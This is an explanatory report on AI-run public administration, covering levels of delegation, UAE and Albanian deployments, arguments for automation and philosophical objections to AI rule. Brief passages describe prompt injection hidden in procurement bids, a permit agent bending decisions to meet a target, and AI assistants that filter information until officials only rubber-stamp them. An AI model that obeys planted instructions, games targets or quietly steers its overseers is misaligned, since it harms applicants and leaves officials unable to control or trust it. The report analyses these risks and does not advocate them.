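# AI-governed cities and states: the case for algorithmic government, competition between AI systems for resources, and who would be in control

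## What it means for AI to govern a city or a state

Algorithmic government is government in which software makes or shapes decisions that officials used to make. Most of these decisions are small, such as whether to renew a licence, which tax return to audit, or which benefit claim to look at first. Software has had some part in them for decades. AI agents are newer. These are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, with little human direction. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government said it would move half of its sectors and services to such agents within two years, according to the state news agency, WAM, in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026).

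Some people want to go much further and let AI systems make most administrative decisions in a city or state. Such an AI-run jurisdiction is hypothetical, as no AI is reported to rule a city or state today. Some critics doubt that this kind of government could have legitimacy, meaning the right to rule as distinct from the ability to rule well. Others are more concerned about competition between AI systems for money, energy and computing power, which they expect to harm people even if each system works as intended.

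### Rule by algorithm, by bureaucracy and by price

The academic word for rule through software is "algocracy". The sociologist Aneesh used it in *Global Labor* (2009), a study of workers in India who did online projects for corporations in the United States. Managers could not supervise them directly from another continent, and Aneesh found that the software through which the work passed coordinated it instead. He contrasted algocracy, which governs conduct through programming, with the older systems of bureaucracy, which governs it through law and formal rules, and the market, which governs it through prices.

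A shopkeeper who wants to renew her trade licence after her lease has run out would face a different obstacle under each system. In a bureaucracy, an official refuses her and cites the regulation. In a market, she can go ahead, but at a price high enough to make her reconsider. In an algocracy, she cannot apply because the renewal page does not open until her lease is in order.

Real systems mix these forms. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher notes that algorithms can sit inside an existing legal bureaucracy. The locked renewal page is an example, since its software enforces a regulation that people wrote. Danaher uses "algocracy" neutrally for any system of governance organised around computer algorithms, and he does not mean computers seizing power and using it for their own ends. He uses "the threat of algocracy" only for situations in which algorithms restrict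 people's chances to take part in public decisions and to understand them.

In this report, "algocracy" has that narrower sense, which is the one that matters for the dispute about AI rule: rule through algorithms that limits how far people take part in public decisions. A government can use algorithms without being algocratic. For example, a search tool that helps a clerk find a file doesn't limit anyone's part in those decisions.

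### Five levels of delegation

"AI governs" could mean that a chatbot answers questions about parking permits or that a machine chooses a country's foreign policy. Danaher sorts the possibilities with a scheme from the debate about military drones. A system with a human "in the loop" acts only on a human command. A system with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, but a person can override it. If the human is "out of the loop", nobody oversees the system. Danaher applies the scheme to tax enforcement. Software might pick audit targets only when an official asks. It might instead comb the data constantly and issue recommendations, summonses or even arrest warrants for officials to carry out or ignore, or it might carry out the whole process itself.

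The scheme is useful but a little coarse. Danaher's tax example puts an official who chooses whether to follow the software's output under a heading meant for officials who can halt a decision already under way. The scheme also leaves out who decided what the tax system is for. A finer scale has five levels of delegation, based on how much of a decision people leave to the AI: informing, recommending, deciding under review, deciding alone, and setting the goals.

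The renewal of a trade licence, the permit to run a business, can pass through all five. In July 2026 Ajman, one of the UAE's seven emirates, completed a renewal with an AI agent. According to Gulf News' *Ajman launches UAE's first Agentic AI service to renew trade licences*, the system notifies the business owner before the licence expires and directs her to an assistant in the government's app. If the renewal depends on a valid commercial lease, the service connects to the municipality and guides her through renewing the lease first.

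At the level of informing, the software would only tell the shopkeeper that her licence runs out next month and which documents she needs. An official would handle the rest.

A system that recommends would also check the lease and the unpaid fines, then give the official the file with a proposal to renew or refuse. Nothing would happen until the official decided.

When software decides under review, it issues or refuses the renewal first, and an official who then looks at each case, or at a sample, can stop or undo the decision.

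When the software decides alone, an official reviews the decision only if the shopkeeper complains. People still set the conditions for renewal, through a law or a council's bylaw, and the software applies them.

An AI that set the goals would choose both the conditions and their purpose. It would decide whether the city should have more restaurants and fewer garages, how much noise at night to accept in exchange for jobs, and whether shops should need licences at all. Voters who elected an AI to office would be giving it this level of control.

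The steps between the levels are not equal. Letting software decide without review changes who catches mistakes, while letting it set the goals also changes what counts as a mistake. How much control a government gives up also depends on how much judgement the decision needs. Renewing a licence under fixed conditions needs hardly any, so a government that lets software renew licences alone may give up less control than a minister who accepts every recommendation the software makes about which company should build a hospital.

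Accounts of the Ajman case can easily confuse who decides to renew a licence with who decides whether the customer qualifies. The National, in *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026), called the transaction fully automated. According to the Arabic announcement in Al Bayan, *عجمان تطلق خدمات حكومية للمتعاملين بلا واجهة مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيل* (2026), the customer remains the decision-maker at every main step. These accounts can both be true, because the customer decides whether she wants the renewal, while the judgement that she qualifies may involve no official at all. Her consent protects her from a transaction she did not want, but if the software wrongly refuses her, she needs someone inside the government with the power to change the result.

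A system's level on paper can also differ from its level in practice. Danaher notes that some data-mining systems use factors too complex to explain in human language, and that the officials who nominally supervise them may be unable to question their decisions. An official who approves everything has let the software decide alone, whatever the formal procedure. In *Algorithmic Government*, a discussion paper from a New Zealand think tank, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) call the large-scale version of this "post-democratic drift", in which authority over substantive decisions passes quietly from people to opaque AI systems while the democratic forms stay in place. As a remedy, they propose that officials write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

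### Where present systems stand

The emirate of Abu Dhabi has probably gone furthest in automating routine decisions. AutoGov, a feature of its government services platform TAMM, renews certain licences and medical appointments without residents having to ask, as WAM reported in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). One resident told Khaleej Times, in *Abu Dhabi's AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026), that he was waiting for a reminder when he got a notification that the renewal was done. But Wesam Lootah, who directs the emirate's digital government, said in Gulf News' *AI Everything Abu Dhabi* that while some processes suit a high degree of automation, in others AI should give professionals better information, and that human oversight stays essential where accountability or fairness is at stake.

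The UAE federal government's Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies, draft laws and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

Albania's Diella is called a "minister", but its function is uncertain. It began as a chatbot on the country's e-government portal and received the title in September 2025, when it was assigned to take part in public procurement. A year later, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, as El País reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*.

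An ordinary city chatbot only answers questions, but Mahboub, the assistant of Dubai's transport authority, shows that such chatbots are starting to do more. According to WAM, an updated version can take a driver through several linked services in one conversation, such as paying a fine and then renewing the vehicle's registration.

| System | Level of delegation |
|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's AutoGov | Deciding alone, for routine renewals under fixed conditions |
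| UAE federal agents | Recommending, in the Cabinet AI Advisor; the plan for other services aims at deciding alone |
| Albania's Diella | Informing; its part in tenders remains unclear |
| City chatbot (Dubai's Mahboub) | Informing, and now also carrying out routine transactions on request |

These placements are based on announcements and press reports, so an outside audit might change some of them. For example, Abu Dhabi's officials may check some of the automatic renewals without having said so, in which case AutoGov would count as under review.

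No known system has reached the top of the scale, where AI would set a government's goals. The Cabinet AI Advisor comes closest in subject matter because it evaluates draft policy, but it does so in light of national priorities that people have chosen. It is also unusual in dealing with policy. Henderson and Scrimgeour cite an analysis of 250 public-sector cases in the European Union, in which governments used AI mainly to improve services, then for internal management, and rarely to assist policy decisions.

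### Why a state is a different case from a city

A city mostly runs services, such as rubbish collection, permits and buses, under laws that a higher government has made. If its software refuses permits unlawfully, a court or a national ministry can step in. A state also taxes, punishes, makes law and wages war, and it has no government above it to correct its mistakes.

The stakes at the same level of delegation therefore depend on what the software is deciding. Software that decides alone about trade licences can close a shop for a week, while in Danaher's tax example it can send someone a summons or have them arrested.

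There is some evidence that governments already divide their use of AI this way. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty uses of AI at the federal, state and municipal levels. It classed a system as control-oriented if it mainly detects violations, imposes sanctions, monitors people or restricts their access to public services, and as support-oriented if it mainly widens access, prevents risks or cuts paperwork. Federal agencies used AI mainly for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight, while cities used it mainly for everyday operations and dealing with residents. States fell in between, often with systems that both helped welfare applicants and screened them out.

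Dedyaev's thirty cases cannot show how common each use is, and he does not claim they do; he was looking for recurring patterns. He also had to put each mixed system under a single heading, which he chose by the function that affected people most directly. The powers of cities and states also overlap in practice. Many cities have police forces, and nearly all impose fines. An emirate such as Abu Dhabi or Ajman has wider powers than an ordinary city but belongs to a federation that handles defence. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI system's success at a city service such as renewing licences, provided under someone else's law, is very little evidence of how it would handle prisons or an army. The UAE's federal plans already touch on coercive power, since the specialised assistants WAM lists include one for tax auditing as well as others for procurement, customer happiness and technical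 support.

### Three kinds of competition for resources

Arguments about AI and competition often slide between three situations that differ in who competes and in what the loser loses.

The smallest-scale form of competition is between AI agents that share a limited resource, such as electricity or computing power. Abu Dhabi's departments share a cloud and a common data and AI platform, on which more than 40 government entities run over 100 AI applications, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to take AI government ambitions to GITEX 2026*. Suppose the agents of a dozen departments had a deadline on the same afternoon and each claimed more computing power to meet it. Their total demand could overload the system, and every department's work would slow down or stop, even though no agent had malfunctioned or gained from the others' trouble. There are no reports that this has happened in Abu Dhabi.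 Since all the users there serve one government, that government could ration computing power or buy more of it.

Competition between AI-run organisations is harder to settle by adding capacity, because the fastest-growing organisation can buy the extra capacity too. These organisations would be firms, funds or agencies in which AI systems make most operating decisions, and they would compete for money, energy and computing power. An organisation that earns more can buy more computing power, which may help it earn still more. This creates selection pressure, meaning that organisations that grow faster tend to displace the others, whatever anyone intends.

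Jurisdictions compete for capital and residents. Investors who dislike a city's administration can move their money to another city, and residents can leave. Economists and political theorists call this exit, and it may discipline a government that does not otherwise have to listen. AI-run jurisdictions do not exist, but human governments already use AI to compete. Sheikh Ahmed bin Humaid Al Nuaimi, who chairs Ajman's Department of Economic Development, told Gulf News that an easier and faster path for investors makes the emirate more competitive. At the November 2026 meeting that approved the federal strategy for AI agents, the UAE's prime minister announced that the country ranked among the world's top ten for foreign direct investment inflows (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026).

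All of this is separate from the commercial race between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to build and sell AI models. People run those companies, which compete for customers, chips and staff. Their race affects what governments can buy. Diella runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi has set up a company, TAMM Global, to license its platform to other governments. But a company does not govern by selling software to a government, and the sale does not make the two competitors. If one of these companies left most of its operating decisions to AI, it would become an AI-run organisation in the sense above.

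The three situations can occur in one place. A free port might attract investors with an AI administration and let AI-run firms settle there, all supplied by a single power station. A quota on electricity might prevent overload, but it would not stop the fastest-growing firm from buying out its neighbours, and it might lead that firm to move to a port without quotas.

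## The case for letting AI run public administration

People who want AI to do more of the work of government usually start with its ordinary failures, such as the permit that takes a year or the benefit that never reaches the family it is for. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, make the fullest version of their case. Luukas Ilves used to be Estonia's chief information officer, and Manuel Kilian runs a government technology centre in Berlin. They expect AI agents to change the state as much as the invention of modern bureaucracy did in the 19th century. Their argument runs roughly like this:

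1. Governments deliver services badly, largely because every case takes up staff time.
2. AI agents can read the files, apply the rules and decide most cases at almost no cost per extra case, and can pass the odd ones to a person.
3. Citizens and companies will use AI in their dealings with government whatever the government does, so an office that stands still will fall behind.
4. Elected people can go on choosing what government is for.
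5. Governments should therefore hand most routine decisions to AI agents, while people set the goals and deal with the exceptions.

On this view, AI decides routine cases alone but does not set the goals. Ilves and colleagues would have legislators choose broad aims while agents adjust "specific rules, thresholds and requirements" with little or no human intervention. But an agent allowed to change thresholds is partly setting the goals. An income threshold for housing benefit, for example, determines who gets money, and legislators fight over such numbers because they make up most of the policy.

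Under the UAE's federal plan for AI agents, AI is to be an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes and improves in real time", as quoted in a Taipei Times opinion piece (2026) that calls the plan reckless. In the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, Ahmed Hisham Al Kuttab, who chairs Abu Dhabi's digital department, promises a "proactive, agile and fully technology-enabled" future. The emirate is spending 13 billion dirhams from 2025 to 2027 and aims to automate all of its processes.

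Other proposals give AI a smaller role. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Agentic City*, agents route requests and guide residents through permits, while city employees handle the problems that need experience. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) also leaves oversight and decision-making with governments and has agents carry out the processes in between.

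### Speed and backlogs

An official works through files one at a time, but a government can run as many copies of an AI agent as its computing power allows, so 10,000 applications need not take much longer than ten. Older software could not do this work because so much government information sits in scanned documents, handwritten notes and registries with incompatible formats. Ilves and colleagues expect agents to interpret this material without anyone cleaning it up first.

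Proponents imagine an agent that must approve 90 percent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. It would check the documents against the rules and issue a draft permit. Another agent would process routine benefit claims with more than 97 percent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. These figures are targets, not measurements, and an agent that only just met the accuracy target would still get nearly 3,000 of every 100,000 claims wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often caseworkers now make mistakes, which varies by office.

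The argument that AI would speed up public administration is strongest for cities, because most of their cases are small and they can undo many of their mistakes by refunding a fine or reissuing a permit. Speed is a decent reason to let software decide such cases alone, with an official available to handle complaints. This also applies to a state's simpler bulk work, such as tax refunds. Criminal trials are different because some of the delay is deliberate, to give the accused time to prepare a defence.

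For states, the more distinctive argument from speed concerns emergencies. Software already blocks some attacks on computer networks before an operator could react. Ilves and colleagues would also let AI agents take other first steps, such as raising alert levels and sending out repair teams, while people supervise and can step in. The agents would be deciding under review, but the review may come too late to matter. Ilves and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking how to stop automatic defences from misreading an ambiguous signal and making a crisis worse.

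The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), which favours the technology, warns that governments without good evidence on where agents help most may invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never scale.

### Like cases treated alike

Two clerks may decide the same file differently, and so may one clerk on different days. Software that applies the same rule to every file removes this variation. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*, an account of the October 2025 edition of the Ilves and Kilian paper, describes programmers turning a regulation into executable logic, testing it automatically and keeping a record of each version. Agents then apply it uniformly.

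This is a good argument for putting rules into code but a weaker one for AI agents, because an agent built on a language model can respond differently to two letters that state the same facts in different words. Ilves and colleagues also want agents to exercise "nuanced judgment", and they hope for a state that is "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic". Some of that personalisation is harmless, since one claimant can get an explanation in Turkish and another in German and both can still receive the same money.

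The case for AI administration relies on both equal treatment and targets for outcomes, but the two can conflict. A permit agent with a performance target would adjust its approach over time to meet it. If it had approved only 85 percent of applications, short of its target, with two days left, it might approve a plan that it would have queried the week before. An applicant whose similar plan was queried that week would have a fair complaint.

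Another drawback of consistency is that a bad rule in shared software affects everyone it applies to, whereas a prejudiced clerk harms only the people who come to her desk. The critics in the Taipei Times cite a self-learning system in the Netherlands that wrongly accused roughly 35,000 people.

Equal treatment matters most in national programmes, where claimants in different towns have the same legal rights, but an error in these programmes also does the widest damage. A government can get much of the benefit from software that only recommends decisions. If officials must record a reason whenever they depart from a recommendation, an auditor can see which officials do so and for which claimants.

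### Bribes and favours

One argument for AI administration is that it could reduce corruption. Officials can take bribes to speed up a permit or throw out a competitor's bid, and they can favor their relatives. An AI agent has no bank account or family of its own to benefit. Ilves and colleagues add that a complete log of each decision leaves less room for abuse. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, took this argument furthest when he presented the AI system Diella and promised public tenders entirely free of corruption, though the project remains unfinished.

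Ilves and colleagues propose a procurement system in which officials would give an AI agent a price ceiling, a risk tolerance and a required level of service. The agent would then negotiate with the suppliers' own agents. Other assistants would help small firms understand the jargon in tenders. This help may matter as much as the negotiation, because it could bring in more bidders, which makes a contest harder for a dishonest official to rig.

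But a supplier who can no longer bribe the clerk can try to bribe the person who sets the price ceiling, or the one who can write the specification so that only one product fits it. Automation probably leaves fewer people worth bribing, but a supplier would gain more from bribing each of them. He can also attack the software. The October 2025 edition lists attacks in which an adversary plants malicious instructions to subvert an agent's reasoning, or uses fake agents that pose as genuine ones. A bidder might hide such an instruction in the text of his offer.

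This may be worthwhile for a city, because a national auditor can inspect the settings. That is much less certain for a state whose rulers also control the auditor. In either place, most of the benefit comes from the log and the published ranking of bids, so software need not make the final decision. It could recommend a winner, and a minister who preferred another firm would have to explain why in public.

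### Service without an application

Many people never claim benefits they are entitled to, some because they do not know the benefits exist and others because they give up on the form. The state often already has the information it needs to pay them. If it has registered a birth and knows the parents' income, it could pay child benefit without asking them to apply. *When AI floods government services*, by TNO Vector at the Dutch research organisation TNO, says that some benefits could reach eligible citizens automatically.

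Fixed rules can handle simple cases, and governments have used them for years. AI becomes useful when a person's situation fits no standard package. Ilves and colleagues give the example of a single mother without citizenship who gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, lacks secure housing and needs urgent care. Designing services by hand for even common life events has cost Estonia millions of euros, so no government will design a service for her particular situation. An AI agent might put one together from existing services. In another of their examples, a resident reports storm damage to her house, and an agent files the insurance claim, applies for relief money and schedules the inspection.

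States have more to gain here than cities because they usually hold the records on income, births and tax. They can also misuse those records more easily, and an agent that finds people who need help has to keep searching everyone's data. Letting software decide alone is easiest to defend when the decision gives someone money. If the software can also refuse or withdraw a benefit without an application, a person may not learn that it made a decision.

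Automatic payment would cost more, too. Budgets for many benefits assume that some of the people entitled to them will never claim.

### Governments that fall behind

Supporters also argue that governments cannot realistically stay as they are. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, the policy writer Samuel Hammond predicts what will happen if the United States government barely changes while AI spreads. In his forecast, governments that adapt slowly break up or shrink to a few core tasks, and private providers take over the rest.

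Hammond expects AI to do to other public functions what ride-sharing apps did to taxi regulation. Cities once regulated their own taxi services, and then the apps replaced licensing with ratings, tracking and flexible prices. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Hammond predicts that residents who can afford it will buy private tutoring, security and arbitration, and that some cities will reincorporate as company towns. In his timeline for 2032 to 2035, lawsuits written with AI overwhelm the courts and regulators cannot keep track of the economy.

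He would prefer political leaders to adapt their institutions quickly and keep a balance between despotism and anarchy, and he does not propose that AI should rule. His forecast is also only one possible sequence of events, with many uncertain steps. The taxi is a convenient example because passengers could see at once that the new service was better, whereas nobody can judge a private court or food inspector that quickly.

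According to ComplexDiscovery, Ilves and his co-authors warn that delay will let private intermediaries fill the gaps and leave governments with systems that others designed for commercial ends. This argument is stronger for states than for cities, because a city that falls behind can borrow a platform or staff from the government above it. It is a reason for a state to become competent with AI, but it doesn't establish which decisions the state should hand over. A tax authority, for example, could keep up with clever accountants by giving its human auditors better tools.

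### Agentic flooding

There is already some evidence of agentic flooding, which is one part of Hammond's forecast. It happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, putting the service under serious strain. Chris Schmitz, a doctoral researcher in Berlin, coined the term.

Many services stay affordable because long forms and confusing websites put off people who have every right to apply. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, writes in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that he asked an AI agent whether the local property tax on his house was fair. It reported that his house was in a higher band than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. He stopped it there, but reckoned it could have gathered floor areas and sale prices, written an appeal and submitted it for about 12 pence. At that price, people have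 little reason not to appeal, even though they may lose.

Local governments face the same problem. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports that a British resident can now use AI to scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to all of them. Boston's chief information officer worries about AI agents that reserve scarce services or submit fraudulent requests, according to the Burnes Center for Social Change's *AI agents are coming for government*.

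In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan (2026) tried to find out how common this is. With a language model's help, they identified 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them, government officials attributed the change to AI.

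Requests had become longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases, more numerous in 60 percent, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87 percent of all cases, AI contributed easily produced, legally fluent text, and people still did nearly everything else by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, and the added volume so far comes mainly from chatbots.

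This evidence does not prove that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that it does. Only 25 of the 84 cases come with figures over time, and some of the series they plot began to rise before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Changes in policy or the economy also affect demand. The method also depends on somebody noticing the problem. An official can recognise a letter that a chatbot wrote but not an ordinary web form that an agent filled in, so the collection may overstate the share of long letters and miss other kinds of flooding. Because the researchers collected only positive cases, their data cannot show what share of services has the problem. Loosemore's figure for British benefit appeals, a rise of more than 60 percent since 2022, shows only that appeals rose after AI tools appeared, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

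Schmitz and colleagues found moderate strain on governments. They do not expect the severe operational trouble that supporters of automation sometimes predict for governments without it, because governments can make it harder again to submit requests and comments. Australia has considered charging again for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Governments added such restrictions in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced AI tools in 21, mostly for a single step of the process.

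Fees and compulsory appointments reduce demand quickly, but they deter poor and vulnerable people first. Automation could avoid this if governments prepare it before a surge arrives. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes other options, such as drawing lots among applications above a certain score, as the British Academy does, and publishing answers so that other people don't need to ask the same question. Automation may also increase the demand it is meant to absorb. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

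Flooding best supports using AI to sort incoming cases, answer routine letters and settle simple claims. Schmitz and colleagues think the danger is greatest where a successful claim is worth a lot and difficult paperwork once kept people away, and they name tax administration and the courts. Both are mainly state functions in which a wrong decision can ruin someone and the law often forbids a machine to decide. They are likely to face the strongest pressure to automate, even though the case for letting software decide alone is weakest there.

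### The knowledge problem

The most ambitious argument for AI administration is that it would use more information than any ministry can. Ilves and colleagues want AI agents to combine records from many agencies, spot needs that several departments share, and keep adjusting regulations as results come in. If that worked, it would answer one of the best-known objections to central planning, that planners can't gather and use enough information.

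The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which customer will wait a week. Prices let them coordinate without pooling what they know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never hear about the mine. A planner who wanted to do as well would have to collect all that local knowledge, and it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people can act on it but cannot put it into words. An experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain how they know.

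Chile tried to run its economy with the help of computers in the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's socialist government had brought much of the country's industry under state control, and in 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to help coordinate it. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes the resulting system, Project Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures by telex to the capital, where software on a mainframe computer looked for unusual changes. The system warned a factory's own managers first and alerted the next level up only if they failed to solve the problem in time. Beer wanted to leave factories as much freedom as possible, so Cybersyn was not quite the kind of central planning that Hayek had in mind.

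During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used Cybersyn's telex network to locate goods and working trucks and direct them around the blockages. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, before the full system was in regular use, so Cybersyn doesn't settle whether Hayek was right. It worked best in a crisis with a simple goal, and its useful part was the telex network, which let people on the spot report what they saw.

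Supporters of AI government can reply that Beer had only a few numbers a day from each factory, while an AI system can read millions of documents, messages and sensor readings. It can also draw out knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, for example by questioning the mechanic or recording thousands of engines. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig develop this idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). As Schmitz and colleagues summarise it, they theorise that agents may make it cheaper to formalise knowledge. This is a strong reply to the claim that no central office could ever handle so much information.

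This argument is weaker against the rest of Hayek's point. Some knowledge does not exist until someone has to choose. A family may not know how much longer a commute it would accept for a bigger flat until it sees two flats and two rents. People also change what they report once a decision depends on it. A factory manager who wants an easy target understates what his plant can make, and a citizen's agent will describe her case in whatever terms have worked for others. More data of that sort would not give a planner a more accurate picture. The economy would also keep changing because companies would use AI too, and Samuel Hammond expects their activity to outgrow what regulators can follow.

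Ilves and colleagues partly accept this, because some of their proposals keep prices. A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that endangers health at the lowest total cost. The agent would then bargain with the agents of private firms, which know how much cutting their emissions would cost. People would choose the limit, and the city could find the cheapest way to reach it without collecting every firm's private knowledge.

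Hayek's objection hardly applies to most of what a city does. To time its buses, a city needs to know where they are and how many people are waiting, and sensors can supply most of that. But if a state let AI decide how many buses the country should build, and how many hospitals or flats it should go without to pay for them, it would need to know what millions of people would give up for each. For decisions of that size, AI's ability to read more data is a reason to let it inform or recommend, but not to let it decide alone.

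## The case that AI may assist a government but must not rule

Many critics of AI rule accept that an AI system could run a city better than its council does, with shorter queues, cleaner streets and lower taxes. They would still object to it ruling, because they believe governing well does not give anyone, whether a machine or an economics professor, the right to govern. They do not object to officials using software to find documents or draft letters.

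The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the argument that someone should rule because he is right about the law. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was more willing to give economic experts political power.

### Expertise and authority

A patient has good reason to take a doctor's advice, but the doctor may operate on her mainly because she has agreed to it. Most people never agreed to their government's authority, and Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that expertise cannot make up for the missing consent, because people may reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if the pope really knows God's will, a government may not force Catholic rules on atheists for that reason. On Estlund's view, a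 justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A mistaken view may still be qualified, but the view that one's own race should rule the others is not. Estlund leaves the exact boundary open, which is a weakness because the boundary determines whose objections count.

By this test, an AI could probably earn authority over the timing of traffic lights, because nearly everyone can agree on what good timing is and check whether it has improved. There is no comparable standard for how much a country should spend on prisons and schools.

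John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes is a harder case for Estlund. Estlund grants in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, but he denies that graduates should therefore outvote everyone else. Graduates as a group may have other features that cancel the benefit. For example, they might still be more racist than their neighbours. Citizens don't have to prove this, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to block the claim to extra power. The objection also applies to AI, since a system could outscore every official in an exam on law and economics and still have biases from its training data that the exam would not detect.

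None of this requires voters to be especially clever, and Estlund accepts that some other procedure might be more accurate than democracy. He compares an election to a jury trial. A properly reached verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth and partly because people with very different views can accept them. Accuracy still matters in this account, because if only fairness counted, a government could replace elections with coin flips and save money.

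*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's orders are useful only if following them is easier than working out the answer oneself, and that in a divided society citizens often cannot tell which experts to trust, or have reason to trust different ones. If one voter relied on one company's AI model and her neighbour on another's, neither model would have authority over both of them.

### The threat of algocracy

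John Danaher models his "threat of algocracy" on Estlund's argument. People often complain that algorithmic systems collect their data in secret, but Danaher is more worried about opacity, meaning that the people under such a system cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
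2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. In some of them, an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products lie side by side. This saves space and time, and the workers know why the company does it, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that public administration will go the same way through a series of changes that each look sensible.

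Danaher argues that a state that coerces people as moral equals owes them a chance to examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code. So he doesn't think the workers understand enough, or that taxpayers need only know that a program picks out likely evaders. He thinks a chance to examine these factors will be hard to provide, because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and each new program depends on many others.

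Danaher sees a trade-off between what people gain from these systems and what they lose in understanding and participation. He does not conclude that governments should scrap them. Tax agencies are short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns that officials would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' hunches, but notes that programmers can build their own biases into code.

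His first premise may be too strict. Jurors deliberate in private and give no reasons, yet most people accept their verdicts because they know who the jurors are, how the court chose them and what evidence they heard. Volkov (2025) makes a similar objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, arguing that opacity can make a system illegitimate, but not by itself. If so, explaining every decision would do less to make a governing AI legitimate than its designers might hope, because people could still ask who had put it in charge.

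### Power in the Algorithmic City

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) uses "Algorithmic City" to mean the network of relations between people that run through algorithms, such as those on social media, search engines and online markets. The term does not refer to a municipality. Lazar leaves out software that only advises a judge about bail or an agency about where to send inspectors. His account of power still applies to a government app that residents must use to get a permit, because the app stands between them and the officials.

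Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. A law does this by threatening a penalty, but people can still break it. Software can remove the option, as the locked renewal page did for the shopkeeper. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and the software makes every forbidden act impossible, so nobody chooses to obey the law. The residents would still have good reason to ask what gave the designers the right to decide what was possible.

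Lazar therefore sets three requirements for anyone who governs. They must use power for justified ends, follow procedures that constrain them and let others hold them to account, and get their authority from the governed community through democratic procedures. Doing more good than harm is not enough, except perhaps in a rare emergency. He bases these requirements on individual liberty, equal standing between people and a community's ability to direct its own affairs. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows how a body can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. Its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures careful, but its authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it.

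Lazar thinks algorithmic power is necessary for protecting people from one another online, so he does not want to abolish it. An AI permit office could meet his requirements if an elected council had authorised it and chosen its purpose, and if residents could hold it to account. An AI that chose its own purposes would lack authority, no matter how good its results were.

### The Chancellor Trap

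A council can authorise an AI to assist and still lose control to it. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that this is a more immediate danger than an AI seizing power. Officials keep the formal right to decide, but the system that drafts, filters and routes information can in practice determine what they decide.

Xuechen Niu takes the idea from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister so that he alone would hold executive power. No one could read all the documents from the provinces alone, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own, and according to the official history he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried messages had gained power by controlling which reports reached the emperor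 first.

The same thing might happen in a city office. In an invented case, a mother asks for extra housing benefit because her son uses a wheelchair and the family needs a larger flat. The office's software labels her letter a routine request for money and sends it to the general queue instead of the disability team. It then searches the 40 documents in her file and passes the five closest matches to a language model. A physiotherapist's report ranks seventh because it covers door widths and not rent, so the model never receives it. The model drafts a fluent refusal that cites the correct regulation.

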